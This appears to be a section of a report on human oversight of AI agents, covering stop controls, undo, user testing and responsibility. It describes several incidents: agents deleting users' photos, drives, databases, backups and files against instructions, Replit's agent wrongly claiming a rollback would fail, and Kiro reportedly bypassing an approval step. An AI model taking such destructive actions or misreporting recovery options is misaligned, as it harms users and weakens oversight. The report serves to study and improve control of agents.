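| The user is watching, with a stop button on the screen | 10 s | 5 s | 2 s | 1 s | 36 |
| The user is watching on a phone, but the control is on a computer in another room | 10 s | 5 s | 60 s | 5 s | 160 |
| The user is doing other work, with a stop button on the screen | 300 s | 5 s | 2 s | 1 s | 616 |

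By this calculation, moving the control to the phone would prevent most of the loss for the user with a phone. For the user doing other work, a faster button would make almost no difference, and only an earlier alert would help. Halving the agent's speed would halve the loss in every case, so limiting how fast an agent can delete things would help protect even people who never touch the controls.

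Time spent on failed attempts to stop an agent is part of the time it takes to reach a working control. Yue spent about three minutes sending messages from her phone before she ran to the computer, and at two emails a second she would lose 360 emails in that time. Reaching a working control can take far longer. In one of the 81 incidents that Wang and colleagues classed as insufficient control, a German man's Alexa began playing music at full volume at 2 a.m. while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and it played until the police entered his flat and unplugged it.

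It is easy to underestimate how long an agent will take to stop, because many controls take effect only after the current step, and a step can be large. One command in Yue's screenshot included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. If a harness lets a command like that finish before stopping, the current step could cover the rest of the inbox. A harness that split deletions into batches of 20 would limit how many emails the agent could delete before it stopped.

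The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, which is roughly true of deleting emails one after another but not of a single action that does all the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent running in Cursor took about nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, along with its backups. Wang and colleagues list this case among 60 incidents with "no timely intervention", and Yue's among 42 in which someone tried to intervene and failed.

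Even the attentive user in the table, with a stop button on the screen, needed 18 seconds to stop the agent. Stopping it in four seconds would not have helped, because PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent deleted everything with one request to the company's hosting provider. Once the agent had sent that request, the provider's computers carried out the deletion, and a stop button halts only the agent.

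Only a control that acts before such a request takes effect can prevent the loss. The agent's account could lack permission to delete databases, or the provider could hold every deletion for a set time and let the customer cancel it. According to the formula, the hold must be longer than the sum of the user's four times. A five-minute hold would have been long enough for the first two users in the table. The third took 308 seconds and would have missed it by eight seconds, so the provider should also send an alert when the hold begins.

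## Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent limits further damage but doesn't reverse the damage already done. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders, and the script correctly flagged his home directory as dangerous. But the test used one variable name for both the folder being checked and the folder to remove afterward, so its cleanup step deleted the home directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late, but he reconstructed most of the data from Git, session logs and other records.

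### How undo differs by layer

Users learn about undo mostly from applications and the desktop. An application's undo command reverses recent edits from a list the application keeps. When someone deletes a file on the desktop, Windows or macOS normally moves it to the Recycle Bin or Trash, where it stays until someone empties the bin. Typed commands such as "rm" on a Mac and "rmdir" on Windows remove files without moving them to the bin. Agents often work through typed commands, so users may wrongly expect the files an agent deletes to go to the bin, as their own normally do.

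| Kind of undo | What it can bring back | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Application's undo | Recent edits in that application | Changes by other programs, and often anything from before the application last closed |
| Recycle Bin or Trash | Files deleted through the desktop | Files deleted by a typed command |
| Version history, such as Git | Saved versions of the files it tracks | Untracked files, unsaved work, and damage to the history itself |
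| File-system snapshot | A disk or folder as it was at one moment | Work done since, and snapshots that the agent has permission to delete |
| Separate backup | Everything copied at the last backup | Work done since, and backups that the agent can reach |

The agent's conversation is another layer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off the later part, but can only partly roll back what the agent did to the world. If a product rewinds only the chat, the files stay changed, but the user sees a conversation from before anything went wrong.

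Whether reopening a closed tab restores unsaved text can depend on the browser and the type of text box. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, typed drafts into test pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich editor, which allows formatting. An agent that closes a tab to tidy up may therefore destroy a draft that its user expects the browser to restore.

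### The family photographs and the D: drive

In 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete temporary Office files, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The agent deleted a folder holding 15 years of her photographs. In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run "rm -rf" on a folder the agent took to be separate and empty. That command deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation.

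Davidov looked for the photographs in the Trash and then in iCloud, Apple's online storage, but found them in neither. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* reported that iCloud had already synced the change and that there was no backup from Time Machine, Apple's backup program. Syncing keeps two copies the same, so it copies deletions too. But Apple also keeps deleted iCloud Drive files for 30 days, and its support staff showed Davidov how to retrieve them. He had expected a different kind of undo and had not known about this one, which would no longer have worked if the loss had gone unnoticed for more than 30 days.

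Google's programming agent Antigravity had made a similar mistake on 27 November 2025. It was supposed to clear a project's cache, the temporary files that a program can recreate. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive While Clearing Project Cache* says that it instead ran "rmdir /s /q d:\", which deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation. The user was a photographer building a tool for sorting pictures. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) explains that he had turned on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without approval. The files bypassed the Recycle Bin and he could not recover them, but he had copies of most of them on another drive.

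Turning off Turbo mode might have saved the D: drive, but Tassos would then have had to recognise the danger in a one-line Windows command, and he said he knew only a little web programming. In July 2026 another Antigravity user reported on Google's forum, in a post titled *CRITICAL BUG*, that a nearly identical command had wiped personal folders from the C: drive. A control on the command would have helped both users more than an explanation of the Recycle Bin.

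Users may also overestimate recovery software. On older hard disks, deleted data often survives until something overwrites it, but solid-state drives can erase it within minutes. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, describes a case in which Claude Code deleted files and recovery tools could list their names but found only zeros where the contents had been.

### The loss of 48,218 files

Programmers have good reason to rely on Git's version history to recover lost work. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds, along with most of the project's Git history. The only source is the developer's post, which quoted messages and logs and has since been deleted.

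The developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the developer told it to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the mirror, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but points to another location, and these pointed to the live files.

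The project's existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror. The script included a safeguard against following links, but reports disagree on why it failed. volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the safeguard checked for symbolic links, and that junctions are a related but different kind of pointer. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that it protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them. Either way, the script followed the junctions out of the mirror and removed 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which it should have removed.

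It also deleted the folders in which Git stores file contents and history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list 7,221 files, about 15% of the number lost, but it could not restore them. If the index covered the whole project, Git could not have restored most of the lost files even with its history intact.

Many of the roughly 1,400 replies on Reddit blamed the developer, who admitted to not using GitHub properly. They had a point, because a copy on GitHub would have been out of the script's reach and might have made the loss much less serious. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) likewise distinguishes between a local Git repository and an independent backup. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, it is unknown how much the developer eventually recovered.

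But a missing backup doesn't explain why the files were deleted. The developer had told the agent not to touch the originals, and the agent wrote and ran a script that deleted them. An enforced rule would have been better than an instruction. If the agent's account had only had read access to the live folders, Windows would have refused the deletions even when the script reached those folders through junctions.

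### Backups that the agent can delete

People tend to assume that a backup is stored somewhere safe. Claude Code was removing duplicate cloud resources for the developer Alexey Grigorev when it ran a "destroy" operation in Terraform, a tool that sets up and removes cloud systems from a written description. According to Tom's Hardware, this deleted two websites, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots Grigorev was relying on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day. As at PocketOS, the same permissions covered the data and its backups, so the backups protected against a failed disk but not against an agent with those permissions.

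*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gathers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, the largest collection of such cases. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. According to the paper, Git often can't undo the damage because it doesn't track files outside the project or those the user has told it to ignore. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

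The 40% figure is surely too high for everyday use, because few people post about mistakes they fixed quickly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found that in about nine in ten episodes of misalignment, the developer lost only effort and trust. In the most serious class, however, 45% of episodes affected something beyond the project, where recovery is harder.

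### When undo destroys later work

Restoring an old version removes every change made since, including other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files in which an agent made an edit and someone later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the later change every time. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's edit, kept the later change. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

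In Git, after a colleague had saved a later version, the command to go back one version removed the colleague's work from the top of the history and left the agent's mistake in place. These were small tests built to expose such problems, so they don't measure how often the problems occur, but they show that an undo button needs to check for later changes before it acts.

### Effects on other people

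Restoring a backup cannot undo some effects because another person has already seen or acted on them. Wang and colleagues found no effective repair in 42 incidents. They also describe a Portland couple whose Alexa recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The employee would still know what was said even if the recording were deleted.

The "undo send" button in mail programs can make people think a sent message can be recalled. The button usually works by holding the message for a few seconds, and it has no effect once the message has left. An agent that sends through a direct connection to the account may skip that delay.

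Other effects can be compensated for but not undone. Suppose the travel-booking agent from earlier sections cancels the wrong hotel room. If the hotel still has a room, the user can book again, perhaps at a higher price. If another guest has taken the last one, the user can get a refund but still has no room. Labeling the cancellation "reversible" because the interface has a booking button would be misleading.

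Repairing an agent's mistake can also do harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists new side harms and communication with the people affected among its criteria for judging a recovery. If an agent has sent 200 customers the wrong invoice, someone should check its correction email before it goes out.

### A recovery checklist

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. The earlier state must have been recorded in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The incidents suggest some further questions to ask before an agent starts work:

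1. What exactly can someone restore, and what will still be different afterwards?
2. Who can restore it: the user, an administrator, or only another company's support staff?
3. How long does the chance last, and is that longer than the user might take to notice?
4. Can the agent delete the saved copy with the permissions it already has?
5. Will restoring it overwrite later work?
6. Who else will have seen the change or relied on it by then?
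7. Has anyone tried the recovery?

The last question needs a test, because an agent's answer may be wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but the rollback worked.

Applied to four of the incidents, the main questions give quite different answers:

| Incident | What survived | Who could restore it | For how long | Whether the agent could destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
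| Cowork photographs | Apple's copies of deleted files | The user, once Apple had explained how | 30 days | Its command did not reach them |
| Antigravity's D: drive | Copies of most files on another drive | The user | As long as the drive lasts | Possibly, if the drive was connected |
| The 48,218 files | A list of file names in Git | Unknown | Unknown | It destroyed the history |
| Grigorev's database | Data that Amazon could still recover | Amazon's support staff | Not reported | It destroyed the user's own snapshots |

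One label per tool, such as "can be undone", may be too simple. Waghmare and Sufi had draft labels for 536 tools on a five-level scale, and Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help. Of the 148 tools he rated, he agreed with the draft on 75 and judged 67 harder to undo. Much of the disagreement was about the surrounding conditions, such as whether an outsider might see the change.

### Drafts and trial runs

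Instead of undoing a change, a system can hold it back until someone has looked at it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this. The agent works as usual, but its changes go into a holding area, and the real files stay the same until the user accepts the changes. After each command, the agent also gets a list of what changed and can return to an earlier state.

YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they were still in the holding area, where a user could have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 interruptions per task, compared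 with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same success rate.

This is a good result for files, but no real users took part. A program answered the prompts, and the damaged projects had at most 41 lines of code. Holding changes back lets users review them carefully, but someone facing a list of 3,000 changed files at the end of a long session might accept them all, just as people accept approval prompts.

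Drafts work well for messages, because a user can check an email in seconds but can't unsend it later. They work less well for bookings, because the fare may rise or the seat may sell before the user approves the draft. Automatic saving has limited use. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks, they found that saving the earlier version of private files would have removed only one of 1,904 approval requests.

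A trial run protects the user only if it is separate from the real data. Guillemot's safety test ran with access to his real home directory, and the mirror was full of pointers to live files. Making a proper copy takes time and disk space, and copying a large database may cost money. A copy is probably worth making before a bulk deletion, but not before renaming a few documents that the user could rename back.

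## Testing whether users can intervene

The most reliable way to find out whether people can stop an agent is a planted-fault test, in which ordinary users give an agent a realistic task and the agent makes a mistake that researchers planned. The researchers record whether each user notices the mistake, judges it correctly, uses a control and stops the harm in time. Interviews and prediction questions are cheaper, but a user who can explain the stop button may still fail to stop the agent from paying for the wrong flight because they are reading their email.

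### Setting up the test

Suppose the company behind the travel-booking agent runs such a test. It builds a copy of an airline's website that takes no real money and asks people to have the agent book a flight to Lisbon on 12 June. The agent does this correctly in most runs, but in one it picks 12 July and buys a non-refundable ticket 40 seconds after the wrong date appears on the screen. Everyone faces the same mistake at the same point, so nobody does better just because the agent behaved better for them.

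The participants should be people like the product's customers, not the technology-company staff whom many studies of agents have recruited.

Before inviting customers, the company should check that stopping the agent is possible at all. A tester who knows exactly what is coming tries to stop it within the 40 seconds. If the tester can't, the product lacks a usable control, and testing 60 customers would only confirm this. Software can do part of the check. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes running a web agent's task to the end, then replaying it and inserting a new message from a simulated user after a set proportion of the task. This tests how the agent handles an interruption, but not whether a real user would have interrupted.

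Keeping the fault a surprise is harder, but driving researchers have a lot of experience with this problem. *PADA-AD Test*, a standard method for assessing how drivers take over from an automated car, gives drivers something else to do and adds the hazard to the simulated road only when the car asks them to take over, so drivers gain nothing by glancing up early. For the booking agent, this means keeping the wrong date out of any plan the user sees beforehand.

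The fault also shouldn't come too early, because a new user hasn't yet had time to trust the agent. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested 106 drivers on a track with highly reliable automation, and the hazard appeared after about half an hour of uneventful driving. Some drivers wrongly predicted what would happen even though they were watching the hazard and had their hands on the wheel.

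Participants also react to being in a test. One programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". This reaction makes people look worse than they would be at work, and paying a bonus that shrinks with every wrong booking helps reduce it. Another programmer learned after the first round that one solution had failed, suspected a trap, and checked more thoroughly from then on. Because such suspicion makes people look better than they would be at work, it helps to have many more runs without faults than with them and to analyse each person's first faulty run separately. Drivers also take over faster as they gain experience with automation, according to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, so researchers often vary the order of their trials.

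### Measures and their flaws

The detection rate is the share of faulty runs in which the user notices the fault. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound runs that the user stops, because someone who stops every booking will also catch every fault. A standard way to combine the two is

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose users of design A catch 70% of faults and stop 10% of sound runs, while users of design B catch 85% and stop 40%. A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.3. B's users are quicker to press stop but worse at telling good runs from bad ones. If one booking in 100 goes wrong in ordinary use, then over 10,000 bookings B would produce 85 justified stops and 3,960 needless ones.

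Needless stops do more harm in some tasks than in others. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested AI models as supervisors of other agents, replaying runs to measure how much damage each intervention prevented. The best supervisor prevented a net 29.1 points of damage. Interventions in runs that were going to succeed anyway changed the result by less than one point. A needless stop would do more harm to a person booking a flight, because it takes up their time and the fare may rise before they start again.

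Damage done is the measure closest to what users care about, but a design can reduce damage without helping anyone intervene. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than how well they corrected it once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong gain in successful interventions. Avoiding bad actions is valuable in itself, but it doesn't show what users will do about the ones that remain. Planting a fault in the task does show this, because every participant encounters it.

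An average time to stop covers only the people who stopped the system. By that measure, a design with which ten people stop it in eight seconds and 50 never do would beat one with which all 60 stop it in 12. The average also hides slow users. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite the argument that designing for the average driver leaves out a large part of the driving population, because reaction times have a long tail. It is better to report the share of all users who stopped the system before the harm occurred, along with the times of the slowest.

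Researchers can also freeze the task, blank the screen and ask users what the agent is doing and what it will do next. Endsley developed this technique to measure situation awareness in aircraft simulators. It can identify users who look at the wrong date without registering it. But asking about the date alerts them that it matters, so researchers can't use the same run to measure fairly how long users take to stop the agent.

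### Confidence and the feeling of control

Asking users how confident or in control they feel is easier than testing whether they can intervene, but their answers can stay the same, or even improve, when oversight fails.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, average confidence on tasks with a silent defect fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5 between the two rounds, although many people had learned in between that they had missed one. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than others, so the ratings cannot be used to compare users.

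A new interface can make users more confident when they are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that shows a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the display a success. These results are tentative because the study had only 12 participants.

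Users can also have more control than they feel they have. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulative designs but made them feel less in control.

Users also cannot reliably predict which failures they would notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who found a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than those who had experienced it. The ratings therefore depended partly on participants' experience with agents. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people won't use a product they dislike, but it doesn't show whether they can intervene.

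### A worked example

Suppose 60 users of the travel-booking agent each have one run in which it picks the wrong date. These results are invented:

| Link | Users who got this far | Rate at this link | Users lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that something was wrong | 42 of 60 | 70% | 18 |
| Judged correctly what it was | 33 of 42 | 79% | 9 |
| Used a control | 27 of 33 | 82% | 6 |
| Stopped the harm in time | 18 of 27 | 67% | 9 |

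Overall, 18 of the 60 users (30%) prevented the purchase. The true rate among similar customers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 43% (the 95% interval). If 30% of 240 users had prevented it, the interval would be about 25% to 36%.

The test lost the most people at noticing, but because the rates multiply, the step with the lowest rate offers the largest gain. If everyone noticed and the other rates stayed the same, about 26 users would prevent the purchase, compared with 27 if everyone who used a control succeeded. These results are practically equal, and a sample of 60 is too small to distinguish a rate of 67% from one of 70%.

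The designer should nevertheless fix the stop control first. The nine people who tried to stop the problem and failed had already noticed and understood it, so a working control would help them directly. A better alert is less certain to help the 18 who noticed nothing, because they would still have to judge the problem correctly and find the control.

The exception is if those nine users acted too late for any control to work. Someone who spots the wrong date after 35 seconds and presses stop at 39 needs an earlier warning, which might also help the other 18. The researchers therefore need to time each link, and they should take the purchase time from the test airline's server, because the agent's display could be wrong.

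Testers should also record whether the order to stop reached the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who questioned Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, about its earlier errors. Its replies became hostile and made further false accusations, so the objection had clearly reached it. An order stuck in a queue would look much the same to the user but would need a different repair.

### When waiting costs less than stopping

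A user who sees an agent make a mistake may be right to wait. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) examined what agents do about their own errors when nobody steps in. The team collected 1,259 recordings of agents using desktop applications and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one.

The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. In one case an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site. It recognised the mistake one step later, reopened the site and carried on.

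| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Errors the agent recovered from | 659 (55%) | 66 (33%) |
| Median steps to recover | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery, in steps | 78 | 48 |

The two columns come from different agents and models, so they don't show that websites make recovery harder. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66%, so the model clearly mattered. Current models may do even better.

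Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 21% of those in which they recovered from none and 18% of those in which they recovered from only some. Recovery may have helped them finish, but agents would also recover and finish more often on easier tasks.

To see when stopping at every error costs more than waiting, let *c* be the cost of an interruption and *w* the cost of waiting. Let *q* be the chance that the agent recovers during the wait, and *d* the extra damage if it doesn't. Stopping at once costs *c*. Waiting first, and then stopping only if the error is still there, costs on average

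*w* + (1 − *q*) × (*c* + *d*)

Suppose an interruption takes two minutes of the user's time, each step takes the agent ten seconds, and waiting does no extra damage. About half of the desktop recoveries took two steps or fewer, so an agent has roughly a 27% chance of recovering within two steps. Waiting two steps and then interrupting if the agent hasn't recovered takes 20 + 0.73 × 120, or about 108 seconds on average, which is slightly better than the 120 seconds for stopping it at once. On the web tasks, the agent has about a 16% chance of recovering within three steps, so waiting that long takes about 131 seconds on average and is slightly worse than stopping it at once.

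The extra damage, *d*, changes this. If the next step is a payment, *d* may be the price of a ticket, and the user should stop the agent immediately. Duan and colleagues counted an error as recovered once it no longer obstructed the task, so a recovered error could still have done harm. For example, an agent that emailed the wrong person and then the right one might meet that definition.

They also built a program to predict, from the most recent steps, whether an agent would recover. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that persisted, depending on the model, so it would have missed at least a quarter of the cases that needed help. They did not intervene, so the study can't show that waiting would have improved results.

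A planted-fault test needs a fault that the agent won't correct and that does harm before the run ends. Small slips that the agent soon corrects belong in the sound runs, where they show which users stop the agent too readily.

### Separating belief from control

A planted-fault test can show that users failed to stop the agent, but not whether better knowledge or a better control would have helped. A two-factor experiment that varies users' knowledge and the control can measure the effect of each.

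Researchers randomly assign half of the users to learn the system description, including what each control halts. The other half spend the same time on an unrelated lesson, such as how airlines set fares. Half of each group, also chosen at random, get a better stop control, perhaps one that acts immediately instead of after the current step. All four resulting groups face the same planted fault. The two stop controls should look alike, because a label such as "Stop everything now" would also teach users what the control does.

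The results might look like this, again with invented figures for the share who stop the harm in time:

| | Old control | Better control |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated lesson | 30% | 50% |
| System description | 33% | 70% |

On average, the better control adds 28.5 percentage points and the teaching adds 11.5. But the teaching adds 20 points with the better control and only 3 with the old one. A company that tested its teaching only with the old control would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

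The results would differ for other products. Teaching users might have had a large effect with Summer Yue's version of OpenClaw, for example, but almost none with Replit's code freeze.

Such an experiment needs more participants than most studies of agents have had. It would need about 190 in all to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% from either factor. It would need about four times as many to find out whether teaching works 20 percentage points better with one control than with the other.

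No published study of AI agents appears to have varied what users know and tested whether they can stop an agent from doing harm. Chen and colleagues varied the oversight arrangement but not users' knowledge. In driving research, *Effects of Training and Display Content on Level 2 Driving Automation* considers training and displays together, but it examines how drivers use and understand the automation, not whether they can stop it from doing harm.

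The closest test of how users' beliefs affect oversight is *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 people wrote a cover letter with a writing assistant. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake. Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better, but they accepted more of the faulty suggestions and their letters contained more errors. Both groups felt similarly in control.

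Rismani and colleagues tentatively suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much. The group with the longer video also had a smaller share of native English speakers, 42% against 67%. Further analysis did not find that this explained the difference, but with 48 people it could easily have missed an effect. A pilot with eight people had found the opposite, with the better-informed group accepting faulty suggestions at half the rate of the other group.

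The longer video explained how a language model generates suggestions and how the software filters them. As Kieras and Bovair would have expected, knowing this doesn't help anyone spot a misspelt word.

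## Deciding who is responsible when oversight fails

When an agent does harm and nobody stops it, people want to know who should pay for the damage and who should fix the system. This is hard to settle because several parties each control part of what happened. Suppose an employee asks an agent to clear out old customer files and it deletes current ones too. Any of these parties could have contributed:

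| Party | What it controls | How it could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request and the answers to approval prompts | Approved a command without reading it |
| Employer | Accounts, permissions, training and workload | Gave the agent access to every customer's files |
| Agent maker | The harness, the prompts and the stop control | Built a stop button that leaves queued deletions running |
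| Model provider | How the model interprets requests | Supplied a model that took "old" to mean "not opened this month" |
| Operating-system maker | What a process can reach | Offered no separate account for agents |
| Connected service | Which requests it accepts and how long it holds them | Deleted the files and their backups at a single request |

The employee sees only a chat box and may not know that most of these parties are involved, just as people booking a hotel through ChatGPT overlooked OpenAI. If the agent ran under the employee's account, the employer may find only computer records showing that the employee deleted the files.

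### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on whoever was closest, even if they had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person blamed in this way a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Here, though, the technology is protected at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

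Elish acknowledges that the operators made a serious mistake. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, and the reading they used instead was wrong. Their false belief therefore came largely from a display that other people had designed. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

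Elish picked famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often this happens. The concept also doesn't settle how much blame the nearest person deserves. Many people would say that users who give an agent wide access share responsibility for how it uses that access. Many Reddit users took this view of the developer who lost 48,218 files and had no proper copy elsewhere.

It is fair to hold users responsible for the access they granted when they knew what they were granting and could have granted less. Often they couldn't grant less, as with personal folders in the early Windows preview. Clicking "approve" is also weaker evidence of fault than it seems. When nearly everyone fails at a task, as Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous command, the people who designed the task bear some of the responsibility.

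Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The same distinction helps in assigning blame. Someone who gives an agent the power to delete files is partly responsible for the agent having that power, but they haven't asked it to delete anything.

### How people divide the blame

How ordinary people assign blame matters because they serve on juries and public anger influences what companies fix. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an AI system that got money for its user by hacking bank accounts, then rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

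| Version of the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI chose to hack, and the story split it into a language model and an agentic tool | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool |

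Most agents resemble the second version, in which the user sets a goal and the AI chooses the means. The fourth version describes much the same events but gives the AI two layers, and people blamed the user far less. Carro and Lagnado recruited the participants for the fourth version separately, and they were older on average, so some of the difference may come from who took part. In another study, they added a developer who had skipped security tests, and people again blamed the user less, even though the user in the new story had left the AI unsupervised.

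How someone describes a system can therefore affect who gets the blame. Readers may blame the user more if an incident report names only "the user" and "the AI" than if it lists each part of the system. But the story had no approval prompt or stop button, so it doesn't show how people would judge a supervisor who clicked "approve".

An AI system can't pay compensation, and courts don't treat it as a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign blame once they learn this. They had 199 Americans act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. The researchers then ruled out the AI and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

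Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension check on both cases, 69 blamed the AI at least once. In one answer, a juror from this group assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI ruled out, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If compensation is reduced by the victim's share of the fault, this change would cut the payment for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000. Under some American rules, a victim who is half at fault gets nothing.

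In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share of the blame moved to the victim, the user or both. That count assumes the company should take on all of the AI's blame, which is debatable. If increasing everyone else's share proportionally is equally acceptable, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). Even the lower figure is a concern for people who lose data to an agent. In one case, an AI deleted business data without asking, after the man who managed the server had ignored two emails recommending backups. When jurors could not blame the AI, they assigned him 41% of the fault on average, although the researchers had written the case to make him seem about half responsible.

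Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability, which would let a victim collect the whole award from either a careless company or a careless user. This would protect victims when the user has no money. It wouldn't help when jurors move the AI's blame to the victim alone, as they did in 23 of the 97 answers.

People who oversee an AI system may not hold its developer more responsible when their own choices are restricted. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible actions. A support system that restricted which actions participants could take made no difference to how responsible they held the AI or its developer.

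### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, went down in mainland China for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, based on interviews with Amazon employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live system it was working on.

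Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. An engineer would normally need a second person's approval for such a change. Wang and colleagues write that the agent "bypassed" this check, which implies that it got past a working control. But the newspaper reports that the engineers did not require the approval, in which case there was no control for the agent to get past.

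Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that someone had set up a role with too many permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

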